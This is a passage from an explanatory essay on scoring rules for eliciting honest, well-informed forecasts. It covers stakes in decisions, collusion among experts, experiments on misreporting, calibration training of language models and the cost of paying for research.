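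These mechanisms don't require risk neutrality, but they still assume that the agent has a probability in mind and judges a gamble only by how likely each prize is. Some people dislike bets with unknown odds and would take a lottery with a 45% chance of winning over a bet on an event they consider 50% likely. Their switch point then reflects both their belief and their distaste for unknown odds. Healy's argument also assumes that the agent treats each question on the list separately, so that choosing a better option in one question is always an improvement overall. Experiments are needed to show whether people behave this way and whether they follow the procedure at all.

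### A stake in what the report causes

A principal usually asks for a forecast in order to decide something, and the agent may care about the decision. Suppose the quadratic rule pays up to K dollars, and the agent also earns b dollars per unit of its report through the principal's decision. Compared with honesty, a report of r loses K × (r − p)² in expected score and gains b × (r − p) through the decision. The net gain is largest at

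r = p + b/(2K),

or at 100% if the formula gives a higher number. For example, if the maximum payment is $100 and each extra percentage point in the report earns a forecaster 20 cents from someone else, b is $20 and the forecaster adds ten points to its belief.

Larger scoring payments shrink the exaggeration but never remove it. If a regulator granted early market access in proportion to a company's forecast that its drug would pass a trial, and full access was worth $100 million, the regulator would need a scoring rule with payments of up to $5 billion to keep the exaggeration to one percentage point. Paying in chances of winning a prize does not remove it either. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) models people who enjoy stating a high estimate of their own ability. If that pleasure is worth n per unit of the report, with the value of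 the prize set at 1, the best report rises by n/2 under the binarized rule and by n under Karni's mechanism, where misreporting lowers the chance of winning by less.

If the principal knows b, it can deduct br from the payment. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* develops this idea for agents with any known interest in the decision. In his main example, a company's chief strategy officer asks a division head how likely it is that a new product will be in high demand, and authorises its development if the answer is above a threshold. The division head gains influence if the project goes ahead but may lose some if the product fails.

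The incentive to lie here is concentrated just below the approval threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60%, the quadratic rule pays up to $100, and approval of the project is worth $4 to the division head. A division head whose belief p is below 60% loses an expected $100 × (0.6 − p)² by reporting 60%. That loss is less than $4 when p is above 40%, so division heads with beliefs between 40% and 60% report 60% and win approval for projects that truthful reports would have stopped. Those with beliefs below 40% tell the truth.

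Under Boutilier's *compensation rules*, the agent receives a proper score minus its gain from the decision its report brings about. In the example, the company deducts $4 whenever it authorises the project. If the division head's gain also depends on whether the product sells, so does the deduction. The deduction cancels the gain, so the agent's total reward is the proper score. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form.

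The deduction has to match the agent's actual interest. If the company deducts $3 when the project is worth $4 to the division head, a $1 incentive remains, and division heads with beliefs between 50% and 60% still exaggerate. Boutilier shows that a principal with partial knowledge can bound the misreporting, and that the bounds depend on how sharply the value function curves. The function only has to curve strongly near the thresholds, which amounts to offering many tickets at prices close to those where the decision changes.

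This remedy looks workable inside an organisation, where the stakes may be modest and the principal knows something about them. It fits drug approval badly because the regulator would have to estimate the full value of approval, perhaps $100 million, and charge the company that amount. The company would have a strong incentive to understate the value. The regulator would also need some other way to reward the company for developing the drug.

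### Advice that determines what happens

An expert with no stake in the decision can still have a bad incentive if the principal follows its advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider a principal who asks which action to take and what will happen if she takes it. She follows the recommendation, observes the outcome and pays the expert, but never sees what the other actions would have led to.

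Suppose one action succeeds half the time and the other always fails. Under the $100 quadratic rule, an expert who recommends the first action and honestly predicts a 50% chance of success receives $75. An expert who recommends the second and honestly predicts failure receives $100. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expert earns more by recommending the action that always fails.

The trouble comes from the term 1 − x, which separates the quadratic score from a sale of tickets and pays the expert when the action fails. An ordinary forecaster can't affect this term, but an expert who chooses the action can. If the principal drops the term and pays 2rx − r², an honest expert expects to earn p², which rises with the chance of success. The expert now earns 25 cents on average from the first action and nothing from the second, so it recommends the first.

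Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from edge cases, all proper rules for this problem work like giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. Each share pays in proportion to how well things turn out for the principal, so an expert who owns shares wants her to take the best action. If the principal also offers shares at a range of prices, the expert buys until the price exceeds what it thinks a share is worth, which reveals how much it expects the project to be worth. With several experts, the principal must not let any of them sell shares short, because an expert who had done so would profit from the project's failure.

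A proper rule of this kind can give strict incentives to report honestly the recommendation and the expected value of following it, but nothing else about the outcome. If the principal also rewarded the expert for correctly predicting, say, how variable the results will be, the expert would lean towards actions whose results were easier to predict. This limit hardly matters when there are only two outcomes, because the expected value already determines the probability of success, but with many outcomes the principal learns little about the outcome beyond its expected value.

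### A stake in the event itself

If a report affects only the agent's payment, a risk-neutral agent's best report stays the same even when the agent already stands to gain or lose from the event. For example, an umbrella seller who forecasts rain for a newspaper might earn an extra $100 from umbrellas if it rains. That amount depends only on whether it rains, so it doesn't change which forecast is best for the seller.

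A risk-averse seller uses the scoring rule as insurance against a dry day. Rain already makes the seller richer, so an extra dollar is worth more on a dry day, and the seller lowers the reported chance of rain to earn more if it stays dry. An honest report of 75% would leave the seller with $193.75 if it rains and $43.75 if it stays dry. With θ = 0.023 as before, the best report is 36%, which leaves the seller with about $159 if it rains and $87 if it stays dry, but leads the newspaper to conclude that the seller expects a dry day.

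Paying in chances of a prize makes the misreporting worse in this example. The seller wants the prize whether or not it rains, but wants it more on a dry day. The best report now satisfies the earlier formula with u′ replaced by the gain in utility from the whole prize. The table shows the best reports for agents who believe the chance of rain is 75%.

| Agent | Quadratic payment, up to $100 | Chances of a $100 prize |
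|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, with or without a stake | 75% | 75% |
| Risk-averse, no stake | 63% | 75% |
| Risk-averse, gains $100 if it rains | 36% | 23% |
| Risk-averse, loses $100 if it rains | 85% | 97% |

Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limit of their rule. They cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can elicit the probability of an event in which the agent has a stake, unless the principal knows the agent's utility function completely. In *Eliciting beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) work out how such stakes bias reports for all proper rules and all risk-averse agents. They also cover agents who can hedge their forecast, for example by betting elsewhere.

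A principal who knows the size of the stake can cancel it. The newspaper could pay the seller a separate $100 on dry days, which would leave the seller equally well off in either weather before any scoring payment. The binarized rule would then work again. When the stake is unknown, the best option is to ask someone else, or to ask about an event that matters less to the agent. A small drug company with a single product is in about the worst position, because almost everything it owns depends on the trial. If the company is risk-averse, this gives it a reason to understate its chance of passing. Any influence the report has on approval gives it a reason to overstate that chance, and the regulator would see only the net effect.

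A non-financial stake can also distort reports. Benoît and colleagues consider people who get extra satisfaction from winning a prize through their own performance. In Karni's mechanism, a higher report makes the prize depend more often on performance and less often on a random draw, so these people overstate their chance of doing well. Benoît and colleagues propose replacing the random draw with a bet on the same person's performance at another task, where the experimenter already knows the success rate. This removes the reason to overstate if the person enjoys winning at either task equally, but people who enjoy stating a high number still have a reason to do so.

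### Several experts who can make a deal

A scoring rule that gives each expert an incentive to report honestly can still let a group of them profit from misreporting together. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, give an example with three experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Each is paid by the quadratic rule with the penalty doubled. If they report honestly, they collect a total of 1.76 if it rains and 0.56 if it stays dry. If all three report 60%, they collect 2.04 if it rains and 0.84 if it stays dry. They gain 0.28 either way and can agree in advance how to split it.

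A group's total squared error equals the squared error of its average forecast, multiplied by the number of members, plus the sum of the squared differences between each forecast and that average. If every member reports the average, the second term becomes zero and the first stays the same. Here the three forecasts differ from their average by 20, 10 and 30 percentage points, so the squared differences add up to 0.14, and the rule doubles this to give a gain of 0.28. Other strictly proper rules have the same weakness whenever the experts disagree, although the best common report may not be the simple average.

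Besides losing money, the principal no longer learns that the experts disagreed, which might have led her to investigate further, and she can't track who forecasts well. She may not even recover the average of their beliefs, since any common report between 54.6% and 63.7% also guarantees the group a profit.

With two experts, the principal can pay each one their own score minus the other's. The subtraction does not depend on the expert's own report, so honesty remains optimal. The two payments always add up to zero, so there is no joint gain to share. With three or more experts this is harder, because the contract has to prevent deals within every subgroup. Neyman and Roughgarden's solution pays each of m experts

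own score − (m − 1)² × (score of the others' average forecast) + α × (the others' average probability for what happened),

where α is a constant that must be either negative or sufficiently large. The last two terms again depend only on what others report. The first two make any subgroup's total depend only on its average forecast, so moving everyone to that average gains nothing. In the example with three experts, the group now collects the same amount from reporting 60% as from reporting honestly, whether or not it rains. The third term ensures that if a subgroup changes its average, it loses money in at least one outcome.

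This rules out guaranteed gains, but experts who accept some risk can still raise their expected earnings by lying together. If three experts all believe the chance of rain is 50%, each expects to earn 1.5 more, on the scale of the example, if all three report 100%. Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether any strictly proper contract can also prevent this.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Every method so far requires the principal to observe the outcome. If she will never observe it, she can compare the experts' reports with each other. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lets customers give several workers the same task and pay only those whose answers match. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) studies contracts of this kind. Each expert in the model can work to find out which of two states is true, and more effort makes a correct finding more likely. The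 cheapest contract that makes the experts work and report honestly pays them only when all their reports agree.

Suppose two experts assess a drug independently and each is right 75% of the time. If the drug had an even chance of working beforehand, an expert who finds that it works expects the other to find the same with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%. Reporting honestly therefore gives each expert the best chance of matching the other's report, as long as the other is honest too.

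The calculation changes when one answer is much more likely from the start. If only 10% of such drugs work, an expert who finds that a drug works should still put the chance that it does at just 25%, and expects the other expert to agree only 37.5% of the time. If the principal paid the same for any match, both experts would call every drug useless. She has to pay more for a match on the rarer answer, in this case between about 1.7 and 2.7 times as much for "works" as for "useless". To set the payments correctly, she needs to know how common working drugs are and how accurate the experts are.

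Even then, honesty is only one *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies from which no expert gains by deviating alone. Two experts who always say "useless" match every time without doing any work, and neither gains by switching to honest research alone. Azrieli argues that experts who cannot communicate may find it hard to settle on the same answer, so the truth can be the natural one to choose. This is plausible when no answer stands out beforehand, but less so when everyone knows that nine drugs in ten are useless.

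Other researchers ask people for more than an answer. In Drazen Prelec's 2004 "truth serum", for example, each person gives an opinion and forecasts how many others share it, and there is an equilibrium in which everyone is honest. Sandroni and Shmaya show how to pay participants in such schemes with chances of winning a prize, which removes the assumption of risk neutrality. But any scheme that compares people's reports needs at least two people with separate information about the same question, and before a trial the company may be the only party that has studied its drug closely.

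## Do people report truthfully when they are paid this way?

In theory, a binarized scoring rule makes honest reporting best for anyone who prefers a higher chance of a prize to a lower one. Experimenters can test this by asking participants to report a probability they have been told. If the screen says that an event has a 30% chance and a participant reports 40%, the participant has misreported by 10 percentage points. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) ran such a test in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and found that people misreported more when they could see exactly how the rule pays.

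### Known odds and an $8 prize

Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn on a screen. The computer picked one at random, and the screen showed the probability of each, such as a 3 in 10 chance for the red urn. The students then reported how likely it was that the computer had picked the red urn, so the correct answer was already on the screen. They did this for ten rounds, with the chance of red set at 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. Their chance of winning $8 equaled the quadratic score of their report.

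About 60 people took part in each version of the experiment. The instructions always stated that an accurate report gives the best chance of winning, and the versions differed only in what else participants learned about the incentives. The table shows how often their reports differed from the stated odds. The last column shows how often they moved an uneven probability towards 50%.

| What participants learned | All odds | Odds of 50% | Uneven odds | Uneven odds, moved towards 50% |
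|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning with each urn, for any report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A description of the procedure in words | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy is best | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

When participants could see the numbers, they misreported more than half of the uneven odds. Most of these false reports were too far off to be slips of the mouse. The average one was off by 17 percentage points, and 40.6% of reports on uneven odds were still false when Danz and colleagues ignored errors of up to five points. Only 15% of these participants reported every probability correctly, compared with 50% of those who saw no numbers.

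Even without the numbers, one report in five was false, which suggests that some people were confused or inattentive. Danz and colleagues attribute 38% of the false reports on uneven odds to such problems and the rest to the incentives.

In another version, participants started without the numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two. In those last two rounds, 27.5% of reports on uneven odds were too extreme, and only 8.7% had moved towards 50%. Danz and colleagues take the rise in false reports as further evidence of a pull towards the centre, but their own figures fit that reading poorly.

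Participants also saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and updated their reports. This task is closer to ordinary forecasting because they had to work out the answer. When the draws had not settled which urn had been chosen, those who saw the numbers reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those who did not.

### Why misreporting is so tempting

If the urn has an 80% chance of being red, a participant who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if it is red and a 36% chance if it is blue, for an overall chance of 84%. Reporting 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%, for an overall chance of 83%. That is a drop of one percentage point, or an expected loss of 8 cents on an $8 prize. Reporting 60% lowers the overall chance by four points compared with reporting 80%.

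The participant sees a loss of 5 points with the red urn and a gain of 15 with the other. This is a bad exchange only because the red urn is four times as likely, and a participant who doesn't combine the numbers correctly may easily miss that. Others might understand the arithmetic but still want a decent chance of winning with either urn. One participant stayed at 50% "because you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways". Risk aversion, measured separately, did not predict who misreported.

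To test the incentives on their own, Danz and colleagues showed 162 other people 11 pairs of winning chances that the binarized rule offers, without mentioning beliefs or reports. Participants knew the probability that each half of the pair would count and chose the pair they liked best. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the probability was 20%, 50.6% chose a pair closer to the centre and 19.8% chose a more extreme one. When it was 30%, the figures were 38.3% and 18.5%.

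Confusion about what it means to report a belief can't explain these choices. But participants had no guidance about which pair was best, so the task does not show whether they miscalculated or preferred a safer pair.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) re-analysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This checks the analysis, but new participants might still behave differently.

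### The effect on a study of gender and competition

Misreporting can change what researchers conclude. In 2007, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men chose to compete more often than women, partly because men were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with 142 students, who added two-digit numbers for two minutes at a time. The students chose between earning $0.50 per correct answer and entering a four-person tournament that paid the winner $2 per correct answer. Afterwards they reported their chances of finishing first, second, third and fourth, for a chance to win $4 under the binarized rule.

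Among students who did not see the scoring rule's payoffs, women gave themselves a 15-point lower chance of finishing first than men who had performed equally well. Among students who saw the payoffs, the gap was only 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Confidence also appeared to explain part of the gender gap in tournament entry only among students who did not see the payoffs. Controlling for confidence reduced the entry gap from 26 points to 15 in that group, but the gap among students who saw the payoffs was 36 points before the adjustment and 38 after it.

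These samples are small, and the 11-point difference between the two confidence gaps has a standard error of about 8, so it could be due to chance. However, Danz and colleagues cite a later study in which 263 people were simply asked to name their most likely rank. It found a large gender gap in confidence, in line with the original study and with the version that hid the numbers.

### The binarized rule against the quadratic rule

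Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule than under a quadratic rule that pays in money.

In the 2010 draft, Hossain and Okui describe an experiment with 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw how many balls of each colour were in an urn of 100 and reported the chance of drawing a particular colour. After ten practice rounds, they made one paid report under each rule. Honest reports earned the same on average under both rules.

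The average squared error was 105.9 under the binarized rule and 170.1 under the quadratic rule, and the difference is just significant (p = 0.044). The draft describes this as an improvement of 8 percentage points, which is the square root of the difference between the two figures. Taking the square root of each figure first is more natural, and gives typical errors of 10.3 and 13.0 points, an improvement of less than 3 points.

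Students moved their reports towards 50% under both rules. When the true probability rose by 10 points, their reports rose by an average of 8.4 points under the quadratic rule and 9.2 under the binarized rule. Students who were more risk-averse moved their reports further towards 50% under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized rule, as the theory predicts.

Each student in this experiment used both rules, so seeing one might have affected how they responded to the other. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) therefore gave each participant only one rule, and again found more accurate reports under the binarized rule.

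These results are compatible with those of Danz and colleagues, because the binarized rule can improve on the quadratic rule and still lead people away from the truth. Hossain and Okui compared the two rules, while Danz and colleagues tested whether knowing the payments helps at all. Danz and colleagues also tested the quadratic rule online, and found that participants who saw its payments misreported uneven odds 39.2% of the time, compared with 25.6% for those who did not.

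Risk aversion may not be the only cause of the pull under the quadratic rule. *Lossed in translation* (2015) shows that loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, can explain both the pull and the habit of reporting exactly 50%. In an experiment, a rule modified for loss-averse people eliminated those uninformative reports of 50%.

### Larger payments and outside stakes

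If people misreport because honesty earns them only a few cents more, larger payments might solve the problem. Armantier and Treich tested this with 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where their budget could pay for much stronger incentives. Participants reported the probabilities of 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, and the quadratic rule paid up to 4,000 CFA francs (about $9).

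The reports showed the usual pull towards 50%. The pull was stronger in another group, for whom Armantier and Treich multiplied every payment by ten, making the maximum slightly more than a graduate's monthly starting salary. The theory predicts this for an agent with exponential utility, because larger payments also make an honest report a bigger gamble.

A third group received a flat fee and only imagined receiving the large payments. Their reports were less biased on average but noisier, and they more often ranked a less likely event above a more likely one. Real payments seem to have made people more careful but also gave them a reason to distort their answers.

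Armantier and Treich also offered some participants a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event occurred. These participants reported lower probabilities for likely events, and the larger bonus had a larger effect. They used the scoring rule to insure themselves against missing the bonus, though they shifted their reports by less than the theory predicts. Other participants could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event. They tended to bet heavily on likely events while understating their probabilities, so the scoring payment would offset some of the loss if the bet failed.

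The bias also depended on how hard the odds were to work out. Participants were more accurate when an event was "a number from 1 to 25" than when it was a range for the sum of the two dice, even though the probabilities were the same. An agent who maximizes expected utility and calculates correctly would treat the two alike. Armantier and Treich suggest that people are averse to ambiguity, and that odds that are hard to calculate feel ambiguous to them.

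### Paying people compared with simply asking them

If payments distort reports, a researcher might do better to pay people a fixed amount and ask them what they believe. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared this approach with the binarized rule and Karni's mechanism, again using probabilities that the experimenters supplied. Both incentive methods took participants more time and effort and produced less accurate reports than the fixed payment. The loss of accuracy was larger under the binarized rule than under Karni's mechanism.

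People with better numerical skills made smaller errors under Karni's mechanism but not under the binarized rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research network that published the paper, participants who found Karni's mechanism difficult often tried harder and became more accurate, which did not happen with the binarized rule. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021), an earlier online comparison of the same methods, found no difference in average accuracy for supplied probabilities.

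This is good evidence against using a complicated payment when people already know the answer and have no reason to lie. But experiments that supply the probabilities don't test whether payment makes careful research worthwhile, which is one of the main reasons to pay a forecaster. The participants also had nothing to gain from misleading the researcher, whereas a drug company can gain a great deal by misleading a regulator. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones.

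### Would simpler instructions or price lists help?

Defenders of paid elicitation can argue that people misreport because experimenters explain the payment poorly, and some evidence supports this. The calculator in Pittsburgh showed participants that honesty gave them the best overall chance, and it removed the tendency for errors to go towards the centre. But participants still misreported 39.8% of uneven odds, and the calculator mainly helped those who scored well on a test of careful reasoning. For the quadratic rule, *Applying Quadratic Scoring Rule transparently in multiple choice settings* reports that a different display and a short learning period helped people understand the payments.

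Describing the procedure in words instead of showing the numbers lowered the false-report rate to 24.5%. Danz and colleagues doubt that participants understood the incentives from this description. More likely, participants believed the statement that accuracy was best and followed it. This may be enough for a researcher whose participants trust the instructions, but a company with millions at stake would hire someone to work out the payments.

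A price list, such as the 100 questions in Healy (2026), *ExpEcon Methods*, replaces the formula with a series of simple choices. It is one of several ways the paper gives of presenting the same mechanism. Each choice is easier to understand than the formula's squared terms, but the list does not increase the reward for honesty. If the true odds are 80%, someone who switches at 70% instead of 80% lowers their overall chance of winning only from 82% to 81.5%. Any improvement in truthful reporting would have to come from people understanding the choices better.

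The evidence for price lists is suggestive. Danz and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Charles Holt and Angela Smith in which a price-list method outperformed the alternatives. However, participants using the quadratic rule saw a table of payments, while those using the price list were not shown how each report affected their chance of winning. The price list may therefore have done better partly because it left out these numbers.

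Danz and colleagues suggest asking only for what the researcher needs to know. A researcher who only needs to know whether a belief exceeds 30% can ask that question and offer a simple bet on the answer. People whose beliefs are far from 30% then lose a lot by answering wrongly, and only those close to it lose little.

A company deciding whether to pay for a trial faces a yes-or-no choice of this kind. In the running example, a company that thinks its drug has a 20% chance of working gives up an expected $10 million if it mistakenly stays out. This is a reason to expect fewer costly mistakes, but the experiments described here tested only scoring rules and related ways of eliciting beliefs, not paying for a test or choosing from a menu of tests. A menu with finely graded options could have the same weakness as a scoring rule, because neighbouring options would be worth almost the same to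 the agent.

### Language models trained with a scoring rule

Developers often train language models by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared this with a reward that also scores the model's stated confidence q. With x equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the new reward is

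x − (q − x)² = 2qx − q².

This payment gives an adviser a reason to recommend the action most likely to succeed, so a model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions, many of which lacked information needed to answer them. The table shows results on similar questions and on six other sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

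| Reward | Correct answers | Calibration error | Calibration error on other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 63.0% | 37 points | 46 points |
| With quadratic score | 62.1% | 3 points | 21 points |

Prompting the pass-or-fail model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its error from 37 to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of correctness and quadratic score.

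The students in Pittsburgh had to work out for themselves how much a misreport would reduce their expected payment. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model over thousands of scored answers, so even a small average penalty for misreporting can gradually change what it reports.

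## What does an honest and well-informed report cost under a scoring rule?

A principal who wants a useful forecast has to pay for both research and an honest report of what the research showed. In theory, honesty about a belief the agent already holds costs almost nothing. Scaling the payments down does not change a risk-neutral agent's best report, so the principal can cut the maximum payment from $100 to one cent and the rule is still strictly proper.

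Research is different because the agent gives up time or money to do it. The agent will study a question only if it expects the study to raise its payment by at least as much as the study costs. The reward for research is the average rise in the value function G as the belief moves from the prior p₀ to whatever belief p the study leads to:

average of G(p) − G(p₀).

Multiplying every payment by ten multiplies the reward for doing the research by ten, so a principal can always get a risk-neutral agent to do the research by paying enough. The amount she must pay depends on the scoring rule.

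Economists studied how to make forecasters honest before they studied how to make them well informed. Kent Osband asked in 1989 how to pay a forecaster who can make a forecast more precise at a cost. Robert Clemen's *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* (2002) builds on the fact that strictly proper rules reward expertise as well as honesty. Clemen described conditions under which such a rule makes an expert gather exactly as much information as the principal wants, but the principal has to know a good deal about the expert's costs. Clemen saw this as an argument for employing experts in-house instead of hiring consultants, presumably because an employer knows more about what the experts' work involves.

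### A study that costs $300

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. For $300, the agent can run a study that will move its belief to either 80% or 20%, with equal chances. Payments cannot fall below zero.

Under the quadratic rule with a maximum payment of 1, an agent who skips the study reports 50% and receives 0.75. An agent who runs it reports 80% or 20% and expects 0.84, so the reward for running the study is 0.09.

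Suppose the principal offers a simple bet instead. The agent says which outcome is more likely and receives 1 if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. The agent wins half the time without the study and 80% of the time with it, so the reward for research is 0.3.

To cover a cost of c, the maximum payment must be about 11c under the quadratic rule and 3.3c under the simple bet. The table shows the corresponding amounts for the $300 study.

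| Rule | Reward for research, with a maximum payment of 1 | Maximum payment needed | Average payment with the study | Average payment without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.09 | $3,333 | $2,800 | $2,500 |
| Spherical | 0.118 | $2,553 | $2,105 | $1,805 |
| Simple bet | 0.3 | $1,000 | $800 | $500 |

The logarithmic rule is missing because its penalties have no limit.

The simple bet does better because of how its tickets are priced. A scoring rule amounts to an offer of tickets that pay $1 if the event happens, and the study is worth something to the agent only if it could change which tickets the agent buys. Before the study, a ticket priced at 50 cents is worth its price. After the study, the agent buys it only on good news and then expects to gain 30 cents. Good news comes half the time, so the study adds 15 cents on average. For a ticket priced at 70 cents, the study adds only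 5 cents. For one priced at 90 cents, it adds nothing, because the agent would refuse the ticket even after good news.

With a maximum payment of $1, both rules offer two tickets in total. The simple bet prices both tickets at 50 cents, where the study adds the most value per ticket. The quadratic rule spreads the two tickets evenly over all prices from 0 to $1, so the study adds only 4.5 cents per ticket on average.

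### The V-shaped rule

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, prove that this holds in general. They look for the rule that gives the largest reward for research when all payments must lie between 0 and 1. A principal who does not know the agent's cost would want this rule, because the agent will then do the research at the highest possible cost. For a yes-or-no event, the best rule offers all its tickets at a price equal to the prior. Its value function consists of two straight lines that meet at the prior, in the shape of a V, and the reward for research is

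average of max(p − p₀, 0), divided by max(p₀, 1 − p₀).

In the example, this is 0.15/0.5, or 0.3. The principal has to know the prior to set up the rule, but not what the study might find.

When the prior is uneven, the two sides of the bet must pay different amounts. Suppose an event has only a 10% chance, and a study would raise this to 40% one time in four and rule the event out otherwise. A bet that pays the same on both sides gives the agent no reason to run the study, because the agent would bet against the event whatever the result. The V-shaped rule might instead pay $900 for a correct bet on the event and $100 for a correct bet against it. An agent who knows only the prior expects $90 from either bet, so the study's result determines which bet is better. Running the study raises the agent's expected payment by $75, compared with $27 under a quadratic rule that also pays up to $900.

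Li and colleagues became interested in the problem through peer grading, in which students assess each other's work and the teacher grades the assessments. The quadratic rule had not given students enough reason to read carefully. Under a V-shaped rule, a student can get the highest score by spotting a mistake that few people make.

The quadratic rule is especially weak when research is not very informative. With an even prior, the reward for a study that moves the belief by 30 percentage points in either direction is 0.3 under the V-shaped rule and 0.3², or 0.09, under the quadratic rule. If the study moves the belief by only five points, the rewards are 0.05 and 0.0025, so the quadratic rule needs a maximum payment 20 times as large to give the same reward. Li and colleagues show that this is the quadratic rule's worst case, since its reward is always at least v² when the best rule's reward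 is v.

The quadratic rule has the advantage that the principal doesn't need to know the prior. If she wrongly believed that the prior in the $300 example was 85%, she would price every ticket at 85 cents, and the study would be worth nothing to the agent. Small mistakes do less harm, since Li and colleagues prove that the reward falls by at most three times the error in the prior. An error of one percentage point therefore lowers the reward by at most 0.03. They also show that if the principal chooses a rule without knowing the prior, no rule can guarantee more than 32 times what the quadratic rule guarantees. The bound is loose, but it means that much of the V-shaped rule's advantage comes from knowing the prior.

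### Paying for an exact belief

The V-shaped rule gives the agent no strict incentive to reveal more than whether its belief is above or below the prior. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* gives an example in which the prior is 50% and an agent who believes 75% receives the same payments for reporting 60%, 75% or 90%. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

In the $300 example this does little harm. The principal knows that the study will leave the agent with a belief of either 80% or 20%, so she can tell which it is from the side the agent picks. But if the study could leave the agent with any belief between 0% and 100%, she would learn only whether the news was good or bad.

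Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule solves this problem in theory. If the principal combines 95% of the simple bet with 5% of the quadratic rule, the true belief becomes the only best report, and the maximum payment needed to cover the $300 study rises only from $1,000 to $1,036. But a report that is ten points off costs the agent only 52 cents on average, compared with $33 under the full quadratic rule.

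The experiments of Danz and colleagues make it doubtful that a 52-cent loss would be enough to deter misreporting. Their participants often misreported when a ten-point error lowered their chance of winning by one percentage point, and here the loss is only 0.05% of the maximum payment. An equal mix of the two rules would raise the loss to $7.69 but would need a maximum payment of $1,538. If people need a noticeable penalty to report exactly, honest reporting is no longer almost free, and the principal has to divide her budget between honesty and research.

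### Limited liability

An agent who runs the $300 study under the simple bet receives $800 on average, a surplus of $500. The principal must leave this surplus because of *limited liability*, the requirement that she never ask the agent to pay her. An agent can collect $500 on average by skipping the research and picking a side at random, so he will do the research only if he expects to receive at least $500 more than it costs.

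Without limited liability, the principal could charge $500 to enter the simple bet. A risk-neutral agent who ran the study would then break even, and the principal would pay $300 on average, the cost of the research. An entry fee of $2,500 would do the same under the quadratic rule, so the choice of rule would no longer affect the principal's average cost. But an agent who ran the study and lost the simple bet would be $800 out of pocket, which many people could not afford or would not risk.

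Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, find the lowest average payment that induces research when the principal knows its cost and must respect limited liability, but faces no upper limit on payments. The solution is a list of bets, one for each possible outcome, from which the agent picks one. Each bet pays only if its outcome occurs, and the prize is

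a / (prior probability of that outcome), with a = c / (M − 1).

To find M, the principal calculates the largest factor by which each possible study result raises any outcome's probability, then averages these factors over the results. Each prize is inversely proportional to the outcome's prior probability, so an agent who does no research expects to earn the same amount, a, from any of the bets. With prior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the prizes are in the ratio 6:10:15.

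In the $300 example, the study always raises the probability of one outcome from 50% to 80%. So M = 1.6, a = $500, and both prizes are $1,000, which is the simple bet again. For yes-or-no events, the rule with the lowest average payment is also the V-shaped rule that gives the strongest incentive under a cap.

The formula also shows that weak evidence is expensive. The average payment is a × M, which is $800 in the example. If the $300 study settled the question, the principal would pay $600 on average. If it moved the belief only to 55% or 45%, she would pay $3,300 on average, because an agent who guessed would do almost as well as one who ran the study.

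Papireddygari and Waggoner also consider agents who use their research to choose an action that the principal cannot see. In one of their examples, a television producer can pay for a study of what subscribers like and then choose between two scripts. In general, no simple formula gives the cheapest contract, but a computer can find it efficiently.

### Paying for precision

The V-shaped rule suits a study that the agent either runs or skips. But an agent can often choose how much evidence to gather, and the rule gives the agent little reason to gather more once it is fairly sure which side of the prior the truth is on.

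*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) considers an expert who must forecast whether a coin will land heads tomorrow. At first, the expert considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely. The expert can flip the coin any number of times today, at a cost of c per flip. The coin could represent the choice between two advertisements, and each flip would then mean paying someone to say which one they would click.

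After n flips, one more flip raises the expert's expected payment by about p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2n²), where G″ measures how sharply the value function curves. The expert stops when this gain falls to c, which happens after roughly

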